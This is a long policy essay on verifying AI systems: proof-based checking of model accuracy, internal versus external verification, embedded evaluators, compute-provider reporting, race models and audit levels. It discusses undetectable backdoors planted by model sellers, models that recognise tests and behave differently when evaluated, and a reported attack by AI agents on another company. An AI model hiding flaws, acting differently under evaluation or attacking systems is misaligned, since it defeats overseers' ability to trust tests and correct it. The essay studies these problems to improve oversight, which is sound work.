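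The seller can help by proving that no model of that type would do much better. Suppose the model predicts whether a borrower will repay from a credit score between 0 and 100, answering "yes" if the score is at or above some cut-off. The seller points out that 10% of all borrowers score below 40 but repay, and that another 10% score 60 or more but do not. A cut-off below 40 is wrong about all the high scorers who do not repay, and a cut-off of 40 or more is wrong about all the low scorers who do. Every cut-off is therefore wrong about at least 10% of borrowers. The buyer can check the seller's two percentages with a few hundred random examples, and if they are correct, a model with an error rate of 12% is close to the best of its type.

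A more complicated model might have a separate cut-off for each of *d* groups of borrowers. Learning a good model of this kind takes a number of examples proportional to *d*. With the seller's help, the buyer can check such a model with a number of examples that grows roughly as √*d*, because the buyer tests the seller's whole list of percentages at once instead of one at a time. For 10,000 groups, ignoring constant factors, learning takes about 10,000 examples and checking takes about 100.

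#### The conditions

The buyer needs its own random examples from the real source, which the seller cannot influence. An honest seller must be able to produce the proof in reasonable time, and a dishonest one must have almost no chance of deceiving the buyer, even with unlimited computing power. For the models with *d* cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee only that the error rate is at most about twice the lowest possible. They also constructed a different type of model for which checking takes about as many examples as learning.

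Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the factor of two for a closely related type. They also proved that the saving has a limit. A verifier that has only random labelled examples and can't assume anything about their source needs at least about √*d* of them, where *d* now measures how varied the models of a type can be. In their method, the seller uses roughly *d*² examples, although about *d* are enough to learn a good model.

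Larger savings are possible under other assumptions. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) studied cases where every input is equally likely. For models that depend on only *k* of their inputs, the number of examples the verifier needs depends on *k*, not on the total number of inputs. They also found that the problem becomes trivial if an honest prover has unlimited time, so it is important to require that the prover run in a reasonable time.

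A verifier can do even better with two provers who compete. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a verifier that has to choose the better of two models, where finding the right answer to a question may take an expensive experiment, such as making a protein and imaging it. The provers report what the experiments would show. When they disagree, the verifier carries out one of the disputed experiments itself and then relies on the prover who was right. As long as one of the two is honest, a single experiment is enough to pick a model almost as good as the better one. To achieve the same precision with one prover, the verifier would have to carry out nearly every possible experiment. Two rival companies with reasons to expose each other's errors might serve as the provers, though in the general case the honest prover would need an impractical amount of computation.

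These results show that an outsider may need fewer resources to check a finding than an insider needed to reach it. They do not show that the outsider can establish anything the insider cannot, because a developer can run both the prover's and the verifier's programs itself. Trager's claim is therefore right about what is possible but can be wrong about the resources an outsider needs. The savings also apply to checking average accuracy, which would be nearly the same for a model that gave dangerous help once in a million answers as for one that never did.

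### When the rule concerns something easier

Many proposed rules limit how much compute a developer may use, which is much easier to check than whether a model is harmless. An inspector checking such a limit may therefore have an easier job than the developer's safety staff. Harack and colleagues found that possible agreements differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. They think states could already verify that partners are pooling AI resources for a shared goal, but that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years of serious effort.

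A fair comparison of internal and external verification has both parties check the same thing. A developer can use its own job records to look up how much compute a training run used. An outsider has to make sure that those records are genuine and that no part of the run took place at an undeclared site. Checking compute is therefore harder from outside, and checking that a model is harmless is very hard for both.

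The objection is right that states do not have to wait until developers can prove that models are harmless, because they can agree on a rule about chips instead. However, they would have less assurance that the rule addresses the danger. Harack and colleagues assume that better algorithms may rapidly increase what developers can do with a given amount of compute, so a model trained within this year's limit might be as capable as one that last year's limit prohibited.

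### When the insider would rather not know

The argument also depends on insiders using the access they have. A developer that finds a serious flaw may have to delay a product, and its managers may find ignorance of the flaw easier to defend than knowing about it and doing nothing. An outsider may discover more despite having less access, because it has no product to sell.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such motives from outside. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to such evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with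 external assessors. It is not clear from the public evidence who is right. If staff did become afraid to report problems, both the company and outside evaluators would learn less about its models.

Such motives affect an insider's willingness to check but not its ability to, so the argument still holds. They are, however, a good reason not to rely on insiders alone. They also show that the definition of internal verification simplifies matters by treating a company as one party, even though the people who build a model and the people who check it may want different things.

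### Five doubtful cases

Control is a set of abilities that different parties may hold. The most important for verification are choosing the system's inputs, reading its weights, seeing its training records, and knowing which system is in use and that nothing else is running. In each of the following cases, the verifier has only some of these abilities or cannot fully rely on those it has.

#### A company's internal audit team

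Cen and Alur classify auditors by who engages them. Internal auditors come from the organisation being audited, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, are independent of it. A company's own audit team is also doing internal verification as defined here, because the company is checking itself. But if the engineers decide which records the team can see, the team has to worry about whether those records are complete and authentic, much as an inspector from another country would.

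Some outsiders may now have more access than many internal auditors. In October 2026, Anthropic began to give "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

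METR's work is still external verification, because Anthropic sets the limits on METR's access. Anthropic also chose METR as the evaluator, which experts told Reuters was a concern. Other outsiders have less access. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

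Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access matters. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator itself. But its point about timing is sound, since testing a finished model reveals little about what earlier versions did inside the company.

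#### A cloud provider and its customer

A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider chooses the program, the data and the inputs, and can read the weights. The provider owns the machines, so it can measure how much chip time a job uses and switch the job off. Each can do things that the other cannot, so Step 1 of the argument fails, and the argument does not show which of them has the harder task in general.

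The same two parties, using the same machines, can do internal verification for some properties and external verification for others. The provider can read its own meters to see how much compute a job used. The customer can test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, while the provider may see only encrypted data. But the customer cannot easily confirm that the provider has not kept a copy of the weights. A government that asks providers to check on their customers can verify through them only what the providers themselves can verify.

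#### A buyer of someone else's model

Under the definition, a company that buys a model, including its weights, is verifying a system it controls. But it did not see the model being trained, and any records it receives come from the seller.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a seller can plant some flaws that no buyer with realistic computing power can detect. For buyers who can read the weights, the proof covers only certain training methods. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies flaws planted only through the labels of training data. It shows that a buyer can work out, to a good approximation, which inputs trigger such a flaw, but only with as many labelled examples of triggering and harmless inputs as the attacker used. It does not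 cover how a buyer would notice the flaw or obtain those examples. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that buyers can sometimes remove planted flaws that they cannot detect.

The theorem means that a seller who no longer has any control over a model may know something about it that the buyer cannot discover, because the seller controlled its training. The buyer can run its own tests to check that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, so verification of that claim is internal. Checking that nobody planted a flaw is external, because it means verifying the seller's past conduct. A proof of average accuracy of the kind described above would not help, since a planted flaw can leave performance on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

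#### A published model with unseen training

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can examine them. Outsiders then have much the same access as the developer for studying how the model behaves, and many of them can compare their findings. But the weights do not come with training records. After Meta published Llama 4 Maverick, for example, LMArena could test the released version but could not tell from the weights how many other variants Meta had tried.

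After publication, the developer also can no longer switch off every copy or know what other people have changed. This leaves some claims that no insider can check. For example, nobody, including the developer, can establish that no one is running a copy with its refusals removed, because users can check only their own copies and nobody has a list of all of them.

#### A model that recognises tests

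A developer may have every ability in the list and still get misleading results because its model behaves differently when it detects a test. This is internal verification, since the developer both controls the system and wants to verify it. But much of the evidence comes from the model's answers, and in this respect the model acts as a prover.

The problem of identity also arises for developers, in a different form. A developer knows that the weights it tests are the weights in use, but it can no longer assume that the model will behave the same way in both settings. The problem of authenticity arises too, since a model's explanation of its behaviour may not describe what caused it. Apollo Research gives evaluation awareness as one reason outsiders need better access, but better access alone does not solve the problem, since developers have it even with full access.

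The developer still has large advantages over an arms inspector. It can put the model in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail each time, and examine or alter the model's internal calculations. No state would allow an inspector to do this to its officials. The developer also faces no trade-off between transparency and security, because it does not need to protect the model's secrets from itself.

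A developer can sometimes benefit from the model's role as a prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that prove each answer correct to a separate verifying program, so the user does not have to trust the model. This requires an exact definition of a correct answer, so it would suit a calculation much better than a request for advice, where harm remains difficult to specify.

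### "Home" and "remote" verification

At the end of his talk, Trager speaks of "home system" and "remote system" verification and suggests that compute providers could act as regulatory intermediaries at home, as financial institutions do. A government does not control its country's banks in the engineering sense, but it can require them to check their customers. Trager therefore seems to divide systems by jurisdiction rather than control. "Home" systems are subject to a government's own laws, and "remote" systems are subject to another government's.

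When a regulator checks a company in its own country, the verification is external because the regulator does not control the AI system, but the company is within its jurisdiction. The regulator can demand records, question staff and punish lies, which helps it get complete information and changes the company's incentives. Even with a legal right to see the weights, though, it still needs a technical way to establish that the weights it receives are authentic and are the ones it asked for.

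Three of the five cases can change category under this reading. When a cloud provider checks how a customer in the same country uses its model, the check is external by control but home by jurisdiction. When a developer tests its own model on rented machines abroad, the check is internal by control but remote by jurisdiction. Verifying the training of a bought or published model is external by control, but it is a home matter if the developer is in the same country. The cases of the audit team and the developer with a test-aware model do not change category as long as the company and its machines are in one country, and passing a law does not stop a model from recognising a test.

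Jurisdiction determines who can compel disclosure, and control determines what a party can find out on its own. The table shows what each verifier can do in the five cases, with separate rows for the cloud provider and its customer.

| Verifier | Choosing inputs | Reading the weights | Seeing training records | Knowing which system is in use | Knowing that nothing else is running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
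| Company's internal audit team | Yes | If the company allows it | If the company allows it | From company records | Only as far as company records are complete |
| Cloud provider checking a customer | No | Not if the customer encrypts them | Usually not | Usually not | On its own machines, but not at other providers |
| Cloud customer checking its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, because it relies on the provider | No |
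| Buyer of a model | Yes | Yes, if the sale includes them | Only what the seller supplies | Yes | On its own machines |
| User of a published model | Yes | Yes | Only what the developer publishes | For their own copy | On their own machines |
| Developer whose model recognises tests | Yes, but the model may treat them as tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, but its behaviour in tests may differ | Only if it keeps good records and reads them |

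## Why safer methods alone may not make competitors safer

A developer that discovers a safer way to build AI systems can either build the system it had planned with less risk, or build a more powerful one with the same risk as before. Trager expects competitors to choose the more powerful system unless each can check that the others are holding back.

### The argument step by step

Trager's argument for external verification has five steps:

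1. More performance costs some safety. For example, a company that spends longer on tests releases its system later, and until then nobody can use it. This relation is the safety-performance trade-off.
2. Each competitor decides how much safety to give up for performance, knowing that the others face the same choice.
3. A safety discovery improves the terms of the trade-off, so a system with any given level of performance is now safer than before.
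4. Competitors respond by raising performance, which uses up some or all of the gain in safety.
5. If each could verify that the others were holding back, they could keep the gain.

Trager draws the trade-off between performance and safety as a curve. The discovery raises the whole curve, and the competitors then move down it towards more performance and less safety.

Their slide is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying competition over AI, points out that risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. A cyclist with no rival to beat may ride only a little faster when wearing a helmet, but competition can lead AI companies to take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit.

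In a 2022 working paper, Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed a mathematical model in which companies choose between safety and performance, much as investors choose between risk and return. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster. The model offers one explanation of how every company could learn a major new safety method and still be selling equally risky systems several years later. Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web app.

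### A game with two rivals

The following game is an invented illustration, simpler than the 2022 model. Two developers choose levels of performance, *p* and *q*. The first developer wins the market with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), a formula that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, also use. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability *cp*, where *c* is the risk added by each unit of performance. Winning without a disaster pays 1, while losing or a disaster pays 0. The first developer's average payoff is therefore

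*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *cp*).

Raising *p* makes the developer more likely to win but also makes the win more likely to end in disaster. Calculus shows that these effects balance when

*q*(1 − *cp*) = *cp*(*p* + *q*).

The developers are identical, so in equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its choice alone, *q* = *p*. The equation then becomes 1 − *cp* = 2*cp*, so *cp* = 1/3. The risk of disaster is one in three whatever the value of *c*.

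If *c* is 0.01, each developer chooses a performance of about 33. If researchers then find a method that halves *c* to 0.005 and give it to both developers, each raises its performance to 67, and the risk stays at 33%. Their payoffs don't change either. If both had kept their performance at 33, the risk would have fallen to 17%.

The table shows what can happen after the discovery. In the last row, the cheat has promised to keep performance at 33 but secretly chooses 55, the most profitable level.

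| Choices after the discovery | First developer's payoff | Second developer's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race, at 67 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 33% |
| Both hold back, at 33 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 17% |
| First secretly cheats at 55, second stays at 33 | 0.451 | 0.315 | 23% |

Both developers would rather hold back together than race, so they have reason to promise restraint. But a developer that believes its rival's promise can raise its own payoff from 0.417 to 0.451 by breaking its own. The rival then gets 0.315, less than it would get from racing. A developer that expects its rival to cheat by choosing 55 does best by choosing 63, and one that expects 63 does best with about 66. Repeating this reasoning leads both back to 67. The promise gives neither developer a reason to expect restraint, because a developer that intends to cheat would make it too.

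Verification can deter cheating. If an inspector catches the cheating developer early enough for both developers to go back to racing, the cheating developer gets 0.333 instead of 0.451, so a chance of detection above about 30% is enough to deter it.

The developers lose the entire safety gain in this game because risk is the only downside of higher performance. If each unit of performance also reduced a developer's payoff by 0.005, they would choose a performance of 20 before the discovery and about 29 after it. The risk would fall from 20% to 14%, compared with 10% if they had kept performance at 20. How much of a safety gain remains under competition therefore depends on what else limits performance.

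#### When performance has reached its limit

In the 2022 model, safer methods do reduce risk if companies are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. These companies have no practical way to trade the safety gain for more performance.

Suppose nobody in the two-developer game can build a system with a performance above 40. Small improvements in safety still don't reduce the risk, because the developers respond by raising performance from 33 towards 40. Once *c* falls below about 0.0083, both developers are at the limit, and any further improvement reduces the risk. At *c* = 0.005, the risk is 20%.

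Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are probably at the boundary already. More careful companies have room to take extra risks, so a small safety discovery may make them less careful. Modeling Cooperation adds that the model doesn't account for safety research also moving the boundary. A method that makes AI systems easier to control might also make them more capable, and some risk compensation would then return. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement even raises the total risk, but the group thinks this is unlikely in practice because the necessary assumptions are too restrictive.

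### How much of the gain competitors might give back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of the effect in a model of three AI laboratories. Each divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. They race through a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three laboratories. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrative assumptions.

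The laboratory that arrives first is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. To show how this affects speed, Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.

If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, they would accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.0025, which equals what they lose by waiting a month for their profits. A laboratory that chooses alone counts only a third of the hazard it causes, because the other two bear the rest, so the required reduction triples to 0.0075. Fear of losing the prize adds another 0.075, bringing the total to about 0.083, 33 times the common rule's threshold. The racing laboratories therefore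 take 18 months, while under the common rule they would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Gan then makes safety research more productive and recalculates how fast the laboratories race. They begin with 50% of their compute in capability research.

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe risk if speed stays the same | Share of compute that racing laboratories then choose for capability research | Catastrophe risk after they speed up | Part of the gain given back |
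|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The laboratories respond as Trager predicts, but their response cancels only about a quarter to a third of the gain, because they have limited ways to use it. Even raising the research share from 50% to 95% only shortens the period from 18 months to 14.6. In the last row of the table, they have reached the 95% limit, so the exception for competitors at the performance boundary applies.

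On these numbers, safety research is well worth doing even without verification, but a binding common rule on speed would reduce risk much more. With safety research 1.25 times as productive, racing still leaves a 66% risk, compared with about 5% under the common rule.

#### Audits that leave speed free

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, it does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by moving faster as it did before.

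The audits could still make companies work harder on safety. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute, the racing laboratories put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. The model probably exaggerates how much compute real companies would put into capability research, because its laboratories earn nothing from customers during the race and so have no financial reason to reserve compute for them. It also doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

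One laboratory slowing down alone lowers the risk less than a common rule would. If it slows to the pace the rule would set, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring. Even when every laboratory complies with the rule, any one of them can still improve its chances by secretly speeding up, as in the two-developer game.

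#### What the estimate depends on

Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, then set the strength of competition to produce that result. His model therefore cannot show that competition makes real laboratories move as fast as they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Speed also does not always rise with the productivity of safety research. When Gan lowers productivity to three quarters of its starting level, the laboratories also race faster, because slowing down no longer reduces the danger enough to be worth the wait.

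Another model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), suggests that safety research can make restraint easier. Two firms choose how fast to improve their systems while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Neither firm faces any danger while both stay below that level, but if either exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, they can keep to the safe pace without government enforcement, because neither wants to cause the disaster. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

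Faster safety progress makes restraint possible in more cases, because firms that keep to the safe pace give up less growth. In the simplest version, if the safe level rises at three quarters of the firms' top speed instead of half, the danger needed to sustain restraint is halved. Steady progress gives patient firms a reason to wait, unlike the single discovery in Trager's example, after which competitors settle at a new level. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain self-sustaining even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

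### People in a simulated race

These models assume that competitors calculate their best choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the actual choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

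The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could each expect about 59 units with no risk of a setback. Players still often chose Unsafe, even in the 90% group.

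The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players were about equally likely to choose Unsafe whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In a level race, an opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just played Safe would choose Unsafe next.

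The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the relationship was reversed. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test the patterns.

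The players could always see each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment did not compare open races with secret ones. It does suggest that seeing what a rival is doing is not enough to produce restraint. The players could not make binding agreements or punish anyone for breaking them. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, while the argument for verification is about disasters that harm everyone.

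### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In his talk, Trager mentions "complicated strategic considerations" without explaining them. One comes from his 2023 paper with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which studies states that can give up safety to win a race for a dangerous military technology. These states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win if they learn that their capabilities are close.

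An earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman helps to explain this. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor's score is its capability minus its chosen level of safety, between 0 and 1. Suppose the leader has a capability of 5 and its rival is willing to abandon safety altogether. If the leader knows the rival's capability is 4.2, it can choose a safety level of just under 0.8 and still win. If it knows the rival's capability is 4.9, it has to choose less than 0.1 to win. A leader that doesn't know its rival's capability has to choose a level in between, which may be safer than the one it would choose if it knew the race was close.

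Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that, on balance, a race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when states know only their own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Such races are usually more dangerous to begin with. In the two-developer game, for example, changing the chance of winning to *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²) makes the race more decisive and raises the equilibrium risk from a third to a half.

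The main objection to the claim that verification makes competitors safer is that revealing capabilities can do the most harm in the most decisive races, where competitors have the most reason to cheat and verification seems most necessary. Many people expect advanced AI to give a large advantage to whoever has it first. If they are right, negotiators cannot dismiss these races as a special case.

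#### What secrecy does to an agreement

The objection concerns how competitors behave when nothing limits their choices. Under an agreement, they have another reason to want information: to check whether the others are keeping to it. To examine this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm's latest system stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time. A firm that secretly races during this time gains a lead before its rival can respond. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and systems stay hidden for six months, this lead equals three months of full-speed development.

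At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can therefore last only if the delay is short enough. Shortening the delay does not help when the danger is too low for firms to want restraint, and may be unnecessary when the danger is very high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten or remove the delay by tracking a company's internal progress. METR's access at Anthropic could do this, though in these models the evaluator would have to tell competitors promptly if the company broke an agreement.

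Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's exception is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result, because information about compliance can sustain an agreement to slow down even though information about capability can intensify an unrestricted race. The practical difficulty is providing information about compliance without also revealing capability.

### Showing compliance without showing capability

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to model weights or infrastructure. The methods included zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments. Such methods may eventually let a verifier confirm that a developer has kept to a limit without learning anything else.

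But even a simple "yes" reveals something about capability. If the limit in the two-developer game is a performance of 33, each developer learns from proof of compliance that the other is no higher than 33. Since both have a reason to go as far as the rule allows, each can also guess that the other is close to the limit. Through the agreement, they have then learned that they are almost level, which is the most dangerous thing to learn in a highly decisive race.

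This matters little while the agreement holds, because neither developer can use the information to race. But if the agreement breaks down, the two would resume racing from nearly equal positions, and both would know it. A government or company that thinks a breakdown is likely may therefore have a good reason to refuse verification, even if it intends to comply.

Negotiators can choose rules that reveal less. Requiring every developer to carry out certain safety tests reveals little about how capable its models are. A limit on compute reveals how much compute a developer may use for training, but not how well the developer uses it. A direct limit on performance reveals the most. However, the rules that reveal the least may also do the least to slow a race. A developer can complete every required test and still work as fast as it can, as the laboratories do in Gan's analysis of the Accord.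 Limits on compute may be a reasonable compromise, as long as negotiators revise them as algorithms improve.

Much greater openness could also work in theory. Gan considers laboratories that publish all their capability findings immediately. None can then get ahead, so they no longer have reason to race for the prize, and they slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Rivals receive the research itself as well as news about who is ahead. Gan acknowledges that real companies would publish late, keep some work private and help foreign competitors, any of which could restart the race.

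### Whether safety and performance conflict

All of this depends on the first step of Trager's argument, that performance costs safety. Trager himself says that the two sometimes go together. Jensen and colleagues therefore represent the conflict by a number, θ, that can be positive, zero or negative. In their model, the odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

(compute spent on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ),

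where α measures how much the extra compute helps. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance makes no difference. If θ is −1, doubling performance also doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster.

They suggest that θ may be low or negative for self-driving cars, because few people will buy a car that drives well but often crashes. The same may be true of some AI products. A company that wants a model to handle its accounts needs one that follows instructions and doesn't invent figures, so improving these qualities makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Developers then have a commercial reason to make such improvements whatever their rivals do, which weakens the case for external verification.

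Customers provide this incentive only for harms they notice and care about. A buyer has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help somebody else build a weapon, and may find its refusals annoying. Competitors can also agree that a safety method would reduce usefulness very little and still not adopt it. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the loss of usefulness is an important influence on whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one. Redwood Research considers the trade-off model very useful for some future situations and poor for others.

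A conflict between safety and usefulness can also return when a developer decides how to use a system it has already built. Jensen and colleagues point out that better engineering may make a self-driving car both safer and more capable, but its maker still has to decide whether to allow it on city streets or only on motorways. City driving makes the car more useful and more dangerous. If a rival opens its cars to city streets first, the maker may feel it has to follow, and the safety gained from better engineering could be lost.

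## Verification within one country

A government can end a contest between two companies by imposing the same restriction on both, but it then has to check that they obey. This is harder with AI companies than with carmakers told to keep their cars off city streets, because AI systems run out of sight on machines the companies own or rent. The government has legal powers that a foreign inspector lacks, but it may not have enough experts to interpret what it obtains. Many proposals therefore give much of the checking to private parties: the firms that rent out chips, outside auditors, or evaluators who work inside the developer.

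### Compute providers as intermediaries

Under international standards against money laundering, governments already require banks to verify customers' identities, keep records and act to stop illicit payments. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar "know your customer" scheme for compute providers, the firms that give developers access to large numbers of AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for these firms. They would help protect models and data from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and deny compute to those who break the rules.

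Suppose a start-up wants to rent 20,000 chips from a cloud provider. The provider finds out who is behind the start-up, as a bank does before it opens an account, and records how many chips the start-up uses and for how long. If the total passes a legal threshold, the provider reports it to the government, which can compare the figure with what the start-up has declared. This gives the government a second source of evidence, because the start-up can't alter the provider's meters. If the law requires a licence and the start-up has none, the provider cuts off its access.

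The meters can settle some questions without any view of the start-up's code. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for most training runs. If each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 20,000 chips can do at most

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵

in the 2,592,000 seconds of a 30-day month. The start-up therefore cannot have passed the threshold in its first month. At full speed it would pass it after 58 days, but chips rarely run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, it would need 145 days. Between those two dates, the provider has to measure how hard the chips have been working. And if the start-up splits the run between two providers, neither will see the total, so somebody has to add up their records.

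#### What a provider can see

According to Heim and colleagues, providers can probably use information they mostly already have, for purposes such as billing, to work out how much compute a job used and broadly what type of job it was, such as training a large model or running one for users. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot tell what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. For the biological weapons claim, a provider could confirm roughly how much compute the developer used to train its model, but not whether the model gives useful help.

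This analysis describes what should be feasible, and Heim and colleagues say that methods for recognising types of job still need to be made robust against evasion. A customer who knows what training usually looks like on the meters has a reason to disguise it. Trusted execution environments might eventually let customers prove more detailed facts while keeping their data private.

Executive Order 14110 began to put part of this scheme into practice. It directed the US government to require providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the rules to American customers, since dangerous models can also be developed within the country. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

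#### When the provider is also the developer

A bank can check a customer fairly well partly because the two are separate. In AI, the computing provider and its customer are often the same company or close partners. Meta runs its own data centres, and in 2024 OpenAI worked closely with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to internal use, so that a company cannot avoid them by claiming that it is not a customer.

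That closes a legal loophole, but the evidence is still weaker. A company that meters its own chips is doing internal verification, and a government that receives the readings has only the company's word for them. A provider that has invested in its customer can more easily be honest, but it would lose money by cutting that customer off. For such companies, a government would need other evidence, such as electricity bills or the network taps described earlier. The bank model works best for customers that are independent of their provider, and these may not be the ones a government most wants to check.

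### Four levels of audit

Auditors can examine what a meter cannot, including a developer's test results and how its managers responded to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Some of the co-authors have a stake in the idea. Several work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and one works for Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification.

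The four proposed "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit. The costs in the table are rough estimates by the people who proposed the levels.

| Level | Access | Duration and cost | What the audit should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company deliberately hides |
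| 2: moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of important systems, samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness, and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed systems and training runs |
| 3: high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated tampering with the monitoring itself |
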